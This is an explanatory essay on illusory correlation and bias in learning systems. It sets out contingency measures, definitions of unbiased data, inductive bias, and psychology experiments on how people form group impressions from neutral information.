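# Can Learning Systems Form Biased Associations from Unbiased Data?

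## What counts as unbiased data, and what counts as a biased association?

People sometimes perceive a link between two variables that are unrelated, or less related, in the evidence they have seen. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. For example, someone who reads neutral reports about two groups may end up thinking worse of the smaller one, even though its members behaved just as well as everyone else. Computer systems that learn from examples also link groups with traits, such as women with cooking. Whether they can do so when the examples contain no such link is disputed.

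A popular view among AI researchers is that biased systems result from biased data. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognizable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, commented that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, disagrees and lists other ways bias can enter, including the choice of problem and the design of the algorithm. She also thinks that much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things. Some of those differences in meaning are matters of simple arithmetic.

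### Measuring a link between a group and a trait

Take 36 people. Each belongs to group A or group B, and for each there is a report of one behaviour, desirable or undesirable.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Undesirable | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 36 |

The counts come from *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020), a dissertation on how people infer links from frequencies. Each of the four inner numbers is a joint frequency, the number of cases with a particular combination of group and behaviour. The totals at the edges give the base rates, which are how often each value of a variable occurs overall. Here two thirds of the people belong to group A, and two thirds of the behaviours are desirable.

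Neither fact shows whether the groups differ. For that one needs the contingency, the difference in how often the trait occurs in one group and in the other. The difference rule, written Δp ("delta p"), computes it directly, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

Δp = P(desirable | A) − P(desirable | B) = 16/24 − 8/12 = 0

The phi coefficient is an alternative that treats the two variables alike and runs from −1 to 1. If a and b are the counts in the upper row, and c and d those in the lower row, then

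φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] = (16 × 4 − 8 × 8) / 288 = 0

When Δp is written as a single fraction, both measures have ad − bc in the numerator, so they are always zero in the same cases. When they are not zero, they can differ in size.

Base rates do not determine the contingency. With the same edge totals, the cells could be 24, 0, 0, 12, in which case everyone in A behaves well, everyone in B behaves badly, and phi is 1. They could also be 12, 12, 12, 0, in which case everyone in B but only half of A behaves well, and phi is −0.5 (Bott prints −0.46, but the formula gives −0.5 for these counts). A learner that looked only at the edge totals could not tell these two tables from the original. If it still inferred that the frequent group goes with the frequent behavior and the rare group with the rare behavior, psychologists would call its conclusion a pseudocontingency.

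Zero contingency can also occur when the two groups are the same size. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) give the example of 40 patients, half of whom take a drug. Sixteen of the 20 treated patients recover, and so do 16 of the 20 untreated patients. An 80% recovery rate may look impressive, but the drug does nothing because the rate is the same without it.

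Some published measures of bias do not separate group size from contingency. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) describes a score that measures what share of the cases showing a trait belongs to each group. With two groups, a share above one half counts as a sign of bias. In the table of 36 people, A accounts for 16 of the 24 desirable behaviours and 8 of the 12 undesirable ones. By this score, A is associated with both desirable and undesirable behaviour, only because A is the larger group.

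### Four meanings of "unbiased data"

Unbiased data may mean data in which a trait occurs at exactly the same rate in every group, whatever the sizes of the groups. These are called zero-contingency data, and anyone with the counts can check that the rates match. Statisticians are more likely to mean a representative sample of a world in which the groups do not differ. Engineers often mean balanced data, in which every combination of group and label has the same number of examples. (A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "angry" for a photograph of a face.) People who worry about offensive material usually mean data without prejudiced content. In practice they get filtered data, from which someone has removed the texts or images judged harmful, biased or low-quality.

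These can come apart even in very small data sets. Each row below describes 36 people.

| Data set | A, desirable | A, undesirable | B, desirable | B, undesirable | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Balanced | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Chance draw | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Even totals | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |

The skewed set has zero contingency but is far from balanced. Balanced data always have zero contingency, but they may not represent the world accurately. If two thirds of people behave well, for example, someone must have discarded or added cases to get a set in which only half do.

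The chance draw fails in the opposite way. Suppose that exactly two thirds of the people in both groups behave well, and that a researcher picks 24 members of A and 12 of B at random. The sampling is fair and the groups do not differ. Still, the 12 people from B will include exactly eight well-behaved ones in only about 24% of draws, and six or fewer in about 18%. A fair sample from two equally well-behaved groups will therefore usually show some contingency between group and behavior, and the estimate for the smaller group will be less reliable.

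In the set with even totals, the groups are the same size and the two kinds of behaviour are equally common, but the rate of good behaviour is twice as high in A. A summary of the totals would not show this difference. AffectNet, a large collection of face photographs for training systems that recognize emotions, has a similar pattern. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) used a second model to estimate the apparent gender of the people in the photographs and counted 142,931 women and 139,922 men. The faces labelled "angry" included 6,962 women and 17,803 men. These were 4.9% of the women and 12.7% of the men, a contingency of about eight percentage points.

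They call unevenness in group sizes "representational bias" and a link between group and label "stereotypical bias". They measure the link with Cramér's V, which in a two-by-two table is the absolute value of phi. The skewed set has only representational bias, while AffectNet, for gender, has only stereotypical bias. A dataset described as "balanced" in this literature can still have unequal cells. For one experiment, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues built what they call a balanced baseline, with 680 angry faces and 6,373 happy faces from each of five racial groups. The groups are equal in size and group and label are not linked, but happy faces outnumber angry ones by more than nine to one.

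Counts cannot show whether the reports' content is prejudiced. All 36 reports in any row could be courteously worded, even in the row with the strongest link, and insults spread evenly over both groups would leave the contingency at zero. Zero contingency also applies only to the variables that somebody thought to count. Hellström and colleagues point out that a designer who deletes race from a set of loan applications may leave in area codes or hairstyles, which can stand in for race.

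Representativeness is hard to judge. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, divide complaints about biased data into two kinds. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it is. It can come from sampling, as when a bank has no repayment records for applicants it turned away, or from measurement, as when bank records omit informal loans that many immigrants took out and repaid. Societal bias can remain even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because accurate data can record objectionable conditions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) draws a similar line between representation bias and historical bias, and adds that different kinds of bias may look very similar in the data. Unequal rates in a table therefore do not show whether the world, the sampling or the measurement produced them.

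Strictly speaking, statisticians apply the word "biased" to estimators, the rules that turn a sample into a guess about the world, and not to data. As *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) explains, an estimator is unbiased if its expected value, the average over repeated samples, equals the true value. An unbiased estimator can still be wrong in any single sample, as the chance draw shows. Statisticians sometimes prefer a biased estimator because it approaches the true value faster as the sample grows.

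### How a machine learns from data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The input consists of features, which are properties that may help predict the label, such as income and credit history in a loan application. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, also builds its own features, such as a detector for a certain texture.

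Training means searching for weights that make the outputs fit the labels. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly they currently fit. A common version, which Hellström and colleagues give, squares the difference between output and label for each example and adds up the results. Gradient descent works out whether a tiny increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats.

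For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of text that developers choose for a task or for the behaviour they want. After that, a model can still learn from a prompt, the text a user gives it. The weights stay fixed, but examples in the prompt change the output. A language model that reads 36 reports about two groups in a prompt therefore has two sources of evidence, the reports and its training data.

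### Three gaps

To call an association biased is to compare it with something, and confusion follows when the point of comparison goes unnamed.

One can compare a learner's belief with the sample it saw. If the rates in the sample are equal but the learner estimates them as unequal, the size of the error is the difference between its two estimates. The psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford measured this error, called illusory correlation, in people in 1976. The comparison doesn't test whether the belief is true outside the sample. Someone who sees a link that the sample lacks has an illusory correlation even if the link happens to exist elsewhere, while someone who correctly reports a link in a badly drawn sample does not.

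The sample itself may differ from the population. Sampling bias, representation bias and measurement bias are all terms for this difference. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an opinion survey that reaches people only at work, which misses the unemployed however carefully one analyses the answers. Spurious features also belong here. They occur with the label in the training sample, but not for a reason that holds elsewhere, like snow in photographs of snowmobiles. A model that uses the snow has learned an association that is present in its sample, but it will have trouble recognising a snowmobile in a garage.

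The remaining comparison is between a model's output and its training data. Dehdashtian and colleagues write that training can induce, propagate or magnify biases. In propagation, the output shows the same link as the training data. In magnification, which researchers call bias amplification, the predictions show a stronger link between group and label than the training data do. Induction in the strictest sense would be a link in the output when the training data have zero contingency.

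Whether a language model's association counts as biased can depend on whether it is compared with the sample in the prompt or with the training data. These comparisons are easy to conflate when studying people, but they need to be kept separate for language models. Suppose a model is given the 36 reports in its prompt and its output says that group B behaves worse. The reports don't support that link, but the model may have learned it from training texts that often described small or unfamiliar groups negatively. An experiment has to rule out this explanation before researchers can attribute the link to how the model processes the reports.

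Historical and societal bias fit none of the three comparisons. They concern the gap between how the world is and how people think it ought to be, and a learner can reproduce them without getting any facts wrong. Outcomes can also be biased when the learner has formed no association. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, using an accurate list of names and a rule based on no belief about any pupil. Hiring of teachers fell behind, so pupils at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons, and most of those under Z were Chinese-Canadian.

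### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

"Bias" also has a meaning that has little to do with prejudice. In his 1980 paper "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations", the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used it to mean any basis for choosing one generalization over another "other than strict consistency with the instances" (as quoted by Gordon and desJardins). This is now usually called inductive bias.

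An example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates Mitchell's argument. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Someone has tried six and disliked them all. Each of the two untried bowls may be tasty or not, so four complete classifications of the eight bowls are consistent with this experience. Each untried bowl is tasty in two of the four classifications and not in the other two. A learner that required only consistency with the data would therefore have no basis for classifying either bowl, or anything else new. To generalize, it needs some further preference, such as one for classifications in which similar bowls taste similar.

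Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a result now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, given any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on unseen cases under the same number of possible truths. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with guesses, on three successive mornings, about whether breakfast will be tasty, which gives eight possible histories. Any method of guessing makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so across the eight histories it is wrong half the time on average.

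Critics object that the average gives every history the same weight. If all histories are equally likely, the past holds no information about the future, so no method works. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that all algorithms are equally good, but they accept that any procedure that maps data alone to conclusions will fail in some situation where another such procedure would succeed. This weaker claim is enough here. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real data are full of regularities, and that neural networks suit such data because they favour simple patterns. In their experiments, even untrained language models with random weights preferred number sequences with short descriptions.

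Mitchell's argument shows that every learner must have some inductive bias to go beyond the data, but not which one, so it does not follow that learners must form stereotypes. A preference for simple sequences, for example, is an inductive bias with no bearing on groups of people. A learner that assumes new members of each group will resemble the members it has already met also goes beyond the data, but from the table of 36 people it predicts good behaviour at a rate of two thirds for both A and B. A learner that tends to pair common traits with common groups would predict worse behaviour from B after the same 36 reports.

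In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) distinguishes two philosophical accounts of bias. On the first, a bias is whatever settles an inference that the evidence leaves open. For example, people see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps or hollows because human vision assumes that light comes from above. On the second, which Johnson credits to the philosopher Thomas Kelly, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Every learner is biased on the first account, but only some are biased on the second. A learner that formed unequal expectations from equal rates might be one of them, because it would depart from the norm of believing in accordance with one's evidence.

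Such a learner is at least possible. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a model that can only draw straight lines, applied to data that follow the curve y = x². Its errors will be systematic, and more data will not fix them, even though the data are sound. Experiments are needed to show whether people or current models have an inductive bias that similarly distorts how they associate groups with traits.

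## Do people form stereotypes from neutral information?

The psychologist Loren Chapman introduced the term "illusory correlation" in 1967. His definition, quoted in full in *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015), also covers reports of a correlation that runs in the opposite direction to the real one. In one of his experiments, people saw a link between words that had nothing in common except being unusually long. Chapman thought the phenomenon was especially important for clinical psychologists' judgments, and his experiments in that field concerned links that people already expected to find.

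### Links that people expect

One of these experiments used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a psychologist tries to read a patient's personality from drawings of people. Watts and colleagues report that 91% of clinicians took unusual eyes as a sign of suspiciousness and 82% took a large or emphasized head as a sign of intelligence, although many earlier studies had contradicted such beliefs. Loren and Jean Chapman then showed students a set of drawings, each paired at random with two statements about the person who had drawn it, for example that he was suspicious of others. The students still reported the links that the clinicians believed in.

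Training does not seem to stop people from seeing links that are not in the data. In 1976 Dowling and Graham paired descriptions of behaviour with the scales of a personality questionnaire, so that no description appeared with one scale more often than with another. Undergraduates reported links for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported links for nine.

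In both experiments, people could have already held the association. Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, calls this kind of illusory correlation expectancy-based and adds that it need not be irrational, since people may have good reasons for their expectations. To test whether people can form an association from the evidence alone, experimenters need groups about which people have no expectations.

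### Hamilton and Gifford's two experiments

Hamilton and Gifford called their groups A and B. In their first experiment, they showed participants 39 statements, each about something good or bad that a member of one group had done.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Undesirable | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 39 |

Desirable behaviour makes up 69% of the statements about each group, so there is no correlation between group and desirability. The participants were 40 undergraduates, 20 men and 20 women, according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Stereotypes*. Another set of teaching notes, InThinking's *Hamilton and Gifford (1976)*, gives 70. The larger figure may come from the second experiment, which had 70 participants.

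The participants knew in advance that B was the smaller group. After reading the statements, they rated each group on 20 traits, such as "popular" and "intelligent". They also went through a booklet of the behaviours and marked whether a member of A or B had performed each one. Finally, they estimated how many of the statements about each group had been undesirable. Half of the participants did the booklet before the ratings, in case one task influenced the other.

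A received more favorable trait ratings than B. Neeson reports average scores of 6.7 for A and 6.0 for B on desirable traits, and 4.4 for A and 5.6 for B on undesirable traits.

The booklet shows where people's memories went wrong. They attributed 74% of A's desirable behaviours to the right group but only 54% of B's, InThinking reports. With undesirable behaviours they did better for B (65%) than for A (55%). Multiplying these rates by the number of statements gives the table that the participants in effect reconstructed:

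| | Attributed to A | Attributed to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 17.5 | 9.5 | 27 |
| Undesirable | 5.8 | 6.2 | 12 |

The rounded counts in McIntyre's summary for students (17, 10, 6 and 6) agree with this. Participants divided the desirable behaviours (upper row) between the groups nearly correctly, but they attributed about half of the undesirable ones (lower row) to B, whose members performed only a third of them. In the reconstructed table, 75% of A's behaviours are desirable but only 61% of B's, a contingency of about 14 percentage points.

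Costello calculated from the original data that participants' answers implied 66% of the majority's behaviour was desirable and 56% of the minority's, when the true figure was 69% for both. These percentages do not match the booklet, so they probably come from the frequency estimates. InThinking notes that the difference on that measure was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for it. The first experiment's case therefore depends mostly on the ratings and the booklet.

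In their second experiment, with 70 women, Hamilton and Gifford made undesirable behaviour more common than desirable behaviour, again in the same proportions for both groups. This time the participants favoured the minority group.

This reversal rules out some simple explanations. If people just distrusted small groups, or remembered bad deeds better than good ones, they would have judged the minority more harshly both times. A preference for the familiar can't explain the results either, because the majority was the more familiar group in both experiments. In both, people linked the rarer kind of behaviour with the rarer group. Hamilton and Gifford thought that people notice and remember such doubly rare events more, though rival explanations don't involve special attention to rare events.

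InThinking attributes the reversal to a change in the instructions, because participants in the second experiment did not hear beforehand that B was smaller. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since later experimenters kept the instructions constant, changed only which kind of behaviour was common, and still got a reversal.

Hamilton and Gifford also suggested that a minority could get a bad reputation outside the laboratory without behaving any worse than anyone else. This could happen because most people meet members of a minority less often than members of the majority, and bad behaviour is generally rarer than good.

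### More groups and other materials

In 1990, Brian Mullen and Craig Johnson combined experiments of this type in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. Costello cites it, with other work, for the finding that people link the rare behaviour with the minority more strongly than they link the common behaviour with the majority. Pooling published results does not correct for failed experiments that nobody published.

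In a 2013 study by Van Rooy and colleagues, participants read about four groups rather than two, with between two and 24 statements about each. The figures below come from Costello.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable statements | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Undesirable statements | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| True share desirable | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Share implied by answers | 62% | 53% | 53% | 62% |

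Groups A, B and C behaved equally well, but people's answers were less favourable to B and C than to A. The answers were no less favourable to C than to B, although C was half the size of B, so the effect did not grow steadily as the groups got smaller. The result for group D is odd because its members did nothing wrong, yet people's answers implied that 38% of their behaviour was undesirable, the same share as for A.

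Costello describes all of this as a pull toward 50% that is generally stronger when people have seen less. This kind of pull toward a default value is called shrinkage. It makes a small group seem worse than it is when good behaviour is common, and better than it is when bad behaviour is common.

The same pattern appears when the groups are not made up of people. Primi and Agnoli found it in 2002 with shapes of different colours, Fiedler and Armbruster in 1994 with letters paired with shapes, and Kareev in 2000 with types of coin that carried different marks. Social prejudice can hardly explain why people link a rare letter with a rare shape.

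### Larger samples

Two teams have since reused Hamilton and Gifford's table of 18, 8, 9 and 4 with more participants. Researchers in this field usually measure effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Carraro, Negri and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology*, tested 123 students in Padua and found large effects. The students rated the majority higher than the minority on a list of traits (d = 1.21) and on eight-point scales (d = 0.99). They also estimated that 39% of the majority's behaviour and 59% of the minority's was undesirable (d = 1.05), when the true figure was 31% for both.

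The effects were about half as large in *The moral foundations of illusory correlation* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2017), which analysed the answers of 240 students in Barcelona. The students estimated that 44% of the majority's behaviour was undesirable, and 52% of the minority's. The paper reports effect sizes as correlations, with r = 0.26 for these estimates and r = 0.22 for the ratings. Dividing the differences by the spread of the answers, as the Padua figures do, gives a d of a little over 0.5 for both. The researchers enlarged their sample after a preliminary analysis, partly on reviewers' advice, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely.

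In both studies, students estimated on average that the minority behaved badly more than 50% of the time, although fewer than a third of the statements about it were negative. A pull toward 50% could not by itself raise the average estimate above 50%.

The two teams' results differ on who is most susceptible. Carraro and colleagues found the effect in both liberals and conservatives, but it was stronger in conservatives. In Barcelona, political views did not predict the size of the effect, though students who attached more moral importance to loyalty showed a slightly larger difference in their estimates.

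### What preregistered experiments found

The largest and most carefully controlled experiments are the four reported in *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*. Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues ran them online and analysed the answers of roughly 1,400 to 1,550 volunteers in each. They preregistered all four, putting their design and analysis on record before collecting data, so they could not choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results.

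Participants read 36 statements about two invented groups, the Niffians and the Laapians. For half of the participants, good behaviour was more common, and the counts were 16, 8, 8 and 4, as in the table of 36 people with zero contingency. For the other half, bad behaviour was more common. Van Dessel and colleagues also varied which group was larger, so that a preference for one of the names could not be mistaken for a preference for the majority.

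The table gives the effects as d. Positive numbers fit the 1976 pattern, in which people favour the majority when good behaviour is common and the minority when bad behaviour is common. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Ratings, good common | Ratings, bad common | Estimates, good common | Estimates, bad common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.11* | −0.44 | 0.89 |
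| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.02* | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.10* | 0.11* | 0.39 |

The ratings support Hamilton and Gifford. All eight effects point in the expected direction, and in every experiment people's preference depended on which behaviour was common. But the effects are small: when good behaviour was common, the majority's advantage was only about 0.1 to 0.2 points on an eight-point scale. The students in Padua had given the majority an advantage of 0.9 points on nearly the same scale. It is unclear why the difference is so large. The students sat in a laboratory and saw each statement for seven seconds. The online volunteers had four or five seconds, and some of those with four said they could not finish reading.

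The frequency estimates fit the 1976 account less well. In the first two experiments, participants were asked how many statements about each group were positive, and some may have forgotten that the totals differed, which would make the majority's share look too low. The later two experiments avoided this problem by asking for percentages. Even then, participants' estimates showed no illusory correlation when good behaviour was common, which is the case that is supposed to explain prejudice against minorities. They disliked the smaller group slightly but did not believe that it had behaved worse.

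Van Dessel and colleagues also looked for the effect in three tests that infer attitudes from quick reactions, but none showed it overall. On the best known, the Implicit Association Test, people leaned toward whichever group they had read more about, even when most of what they had read was bad. Carraro and colleagues had found a strong preference for the majority on this test, but their students saw only the version with mostly good behaviour, so familiarity may explain the preference. The other two tests gave such inconsistent scores for the same person that a null result on them is only weak evidence against the effect.

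These were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure. No preregistered study seems to have repeated the 1976 experiments as Hamilton and Gifford ran them.

### How far the laboratory is from society

People can therefore form a slight preference between two groups from statements that give them no reason to prefer either. Whether this preference is a stereotype depends on the definition. McGarty, Yzerbyt and Spears (2002), in *Stereotypes as Explanations*, use the word for any impression of a group, accurate or not, and by that definition the participants formed stereotypes.

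However, the students in Padua formed these impressions after about five minutes of reading and the online volunteers after about three, and both gave their opinions in the same session. They had no history with the groups and nothing to gain or lose by judging them. In ordinary life, as InThinking points out, people may also be competing with another group for money, be afraid of it, or have dealt with its members for years. These experiments cannot show whether an effect of 0.2 points after three minutes would grow with time or disappear with more evidence.

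Many people also share the same stereotypes. McGarty and colleagues doubt that people form these separately by living in similar surroundings and seeing similar things, because they often share stereotypes of groups they have never met. Members of a group also influence one another, so their views of outsiders become more alike. Someone who has never met a member of a minority has no sample of behaviour to misjudge, and must have got the stereotype from other people.

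## Is the human effect an error or a reasonable inference?

Hamilton and Gifford's participants read about two groups with the same proportion of good and bad behaviour, yet they preferred the larger group. Whether this was a mistake depends on how they formed the preference. If they remembered the smaller group's bad acts and forgot the rest, they were misled. But a careful statistician would also treat 13 statements about the smaller group differently from 26 about the larger one, and might have good reasons to reach unequal estimates.

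### Do people remember rare events better?

Hamilton and Gifford explained the effect by what psychologists call paired distinctiveness. On this view, the minority's bad acts are memorable because both the group and the behavior are rare, so people later overestimate how often those acts happened. If this is right, people should remember the minority's bad acts better than anything else they read.

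Some early results fitted the idea that people form the biased impression because they remember the doubly rare behaviours, group B's bad acts, especially well. In a free recall task in 1985, Hamilton and colleagues found that participants recalled more of these behaviours than of the other kinds. Two studies from 1994 found that people were also quickest to match them to the right group. But Bott points out that both results could be a consequence of the biased impression instead of its cause. Someone who has already decided that group B is worse will think of B's bad acts first and will be quick to attribute a bad act to B.

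Biased guessing could explain why participants given the 1976 booklet correctly attributed 65% of the minority's undesirable behaviours but 55% of the majority's, even if they remembered both groups' behaviours equally well. Suppose they remembered the group for 20% of each group's undesirable behaviours and guessed the rest, choosing the minority 56% of the time. They would then be right about 20% + 80% × 0.56 = 65% of the minority's undesirable behaviours and 20% + 80% × 0.44 = 55% of the majority's.

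To separate the two, Klauer and Meiser (2000), in *A Source-Monitoring Analysis of Illusory Correlations*, used a memory test that mixes the statements people have read with new ones. For each statement, participants decide whether it is old or new and, if they think it is old, which group it described. The statistical model behind the test allows for three routes to the answer "group A" when the statement really was about A:

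P("A") = D × d + D × (1 − d) × g + (1 − D) × b × g

D is the chance of recognizing the statement, and d is the chance of also remembering its group. Someone who recognizes the statement but has forgotten its group guesses A with probability g. Someone who does not recognize it guesses that it is old with probability b and, if so, guesses a group. New statements never had a group, so people's answers to them show how they guess.

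According to Bott, experiments of this kind found that people recognized statements about the two groups equally well and remembered equally well which group each statement described. Their memory differed only between desirable and undesirable behaviour, regardless of group. The bias was in their guesses. When people had forgotten which group did something good, they tended to credit the majority. Bulli and Primi (2006), in *Illusory correlation and cognitive processes*, found the same in children, who had read about 10 good and four bad things done by a group called the Pines, and five good and two bad things done by a group called the Firs.

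In Bott's own experiment, the more a participant's ratings favoured one group, the more often that participant guessed that this group had performed the good behaviours. The ratings were unrelated to how well the participant remembered anything. These results don't show where the opinions came from, but a special memory for rare events seems an unlikely source.

### Inferring a link from totals

Klaus Fiedler and colleagues explain the effect as a pseudocontingency, in which people use the overall totals to associate the common group with the common behavior and the rare group with the rare behavior. Unlike paired distinctiveness, this account predicts a bias against the minority even if none of its members ever does anything bad.

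Experimenters have tested that prediction directly. In Bott's experiment, participants read about two groups in two towns. These were the counts for Town X:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Undesirable | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 6 | 24 |

All of B's behaviour is good, against two thirds of A's, so phi is −0.33. Participants still tended to favour A. Other teams have found the same result when the doubly rare combination was absent, including in experiments where people chose between options that could win or lose. This is the strongest evidence against paired distinctiveness, because people cannot give extra attention to an event that never occurred.

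Using two towns allows another explanation. In Town Y the totals were reversed, with mostly B members and mostly bad behaviour. The town with more A members was therefore also the nicer town, and participants might have reasoned from that difference between towns. *Contingency inferences from base rates* (Pivecka, Ingendahl and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Vogel and colleagues that rules this out. For each of four diseases, participants saw which of two treatments each of 12 patients had received and whether the patient got better. Across the diseases, how often a treatment was given was unrelated to how often patients recovered. Within each disease, people still judged that the common treatment led to the common outcome, although the true relationship was always the opposite.

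Fiedler and Freytag found in 2004 that people infer such links even when they see only the totals and never learn which group goes with which behaviour, so these participants had no counts of the combinations to forget or distort. Other experiments found a stronger effect in people with less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Both findings make sense if people rely on totals when they cannot keep track of the combinations.

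Defenders of the account think this is often a good strategy. Two totals are easier to remember than four counts, and Pivecka and colleagues cite simulations in which two things that were both frequent in a sample usually went together in the population. How well this applies to judgments about people depends on whether real groups and traits resemble the simulated ones. But in the experiments above, the strategy led people to infer an association with the wrong sign.

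### Learning about the majority first

*Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation* (Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues, 2009) also explains the effect by attention, but differs on what attracts it. People meet the majority more often, so they form an impression of it first and associate it with the most common behaviour. When they turn to the minority, they look for what distinguishes it from the majority. In the 1976 experiment, that would be its bad behaviour.

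The theory comes from research on how people learn categories. In 1988 Medin and Edelson taught participants to diagnose invented diseases, some of them three times as common as others. Every patient with a common disease might have a headache and a rash, and every patient with its rare counterpart a stomach ache and a rash. When a new patient had a headache and a stomach ache, people tended to choose the rare disease, even though the common one was more likely. The explanation is that they had already linked the rash with the common disease, so they concentrated on the stomach ache when learning about the rare one and formed an unusually strong link. Sherman and colleagues replaced symptoms with character traits and diseases with groups. Participants assigned people who had both groups' distinguishing traits to the rare group 51% of the time and to the common group 35%.

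Another of their experiments used the counts 16, 8, 8 and 4 but replaced good and bad behaviour with two good traits. For some participants, most people in both groups were intelligent and the rest were friendly. On a ten-point scale, the 55 students rated the majority higher on the common trait (7.44 against 6.91) and the minority higher on the rare one (6.44 against 5.80). The overall pattern narrowly missed statistical significance.

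Sherman and colleagues argue that no other theory can explain this result, but the alternatives they discuss do not include pseudocontingency, which predicts exactly this pairing of common with common and rare with rare. Their theory has more trouble with the empty cell, where the minority never behaves badly, because people looking for what sets the minority apart would have no bad behaviour to notice.

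In a further experiment, the groups really differed. The common trait described 24 members of the majority and 12 of the minority, while the rare trait described three and six. Each trait therefore described twice as many members of one group as of the other. Participants still saw a larger difference between the groups on the rare trait, and they placed new people who showed both traits in the minority 58% of the time. Sherman and colleagues take this as a sign of extra attention to the minority. But because the groups differed in size, the rare trait described 33% of the minority and 11% of the majority, a ratio of three to one, while the common trait described 89% of the majority and 67% of the minority, a ratio of 1.3 to one. If the traits occur independently within each group, Bayes' theorem gives a 60% chance that someone with both belongs to the minority, which is close to the participants'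 58%. Sherman and colleagues note that a correct answer requires further assumptions of this kind.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that measured attention. Two behaviours by members of the same group appeared side by side for five seconds, one showing the common trait and one the rare trait. An X then appeared beside one of them, and participants pressed a button to show where it was. People respond faster to a spot they are already looking at. Participants responded faster for the majority when the X was beside the common trait (910 milliseconds against 976), and for the minority when it was beside the rare trait (916 against 993). These differences fit the theory, but the study had only 66 participants and the statistical support was borderline. A 1992 study of reading times also found that people lingered slightly over the majority's rare behaviours, which the theory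 does not predict. Sherman and colleagues think that illusory correlation has several causes, of which attention is one, and that no single theory explains every finding.

### A pull toward one half

These explanations all treat the effect as a by-product of how people learn or simplify. Costello and Watts (2019) argue that it is not an error. They start by distinguishing a sample from the population it came from. Suppose that nobody in a sample of two people has a certain trait, and nobody in a sample of 20 from another population has it either. If a quarter of each population had the trait, a sample of two would miss it 56% of the time, but a sample of 20 would miss it only 0.3% of the time. It would therefore be foolish to draw the same conclusion about both populations.

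For cases like this, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived what is now known as the Rule of Succession. If K of N cases have a trait, and nothing else is known, the estimate for the population is

(K + 1) / (N + 2)

If we assume that every possible rate of a trait is equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate after seeing K cases in a sample of N people is (K + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding one person with the trait and one without to the sample. The estimate is 1/4 after seeing two people without the trait, and 1/22 after seeing 20. Costello and Watts illustrate the rule with a simulation that picks a rate at random, draws a sample, and repeats this thousands of times. Among samples with K cases out of N, the average rate that produced them matches this formula.

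For undesirable behaviour in the 1976 table, the rule gives (8 + 1)/(26 + 2) = 0.32 for the majority and (4 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 0.33 for the minority. Someone who followed it would therefore expect worse behaviour from the minority, as the participants did. But the gap would be only about 0.01, compared with about 0.10 in the participants' answers.

Costello and Watts bring the rule's estimates closer to people's answers by adding random forgetting. If people forget statements at random and apply the rule to the few they remember, both samples shrink and the pull toward one half strengthens. With a forgetting rate of 80%, chosen to approximate people's answers, simulated estimates of undesirable behaviour are 0.36 and 0.40. This account resembles an older one, in which people learn less about the smaller group, but in this account the pull toward one half is sound reasoning.

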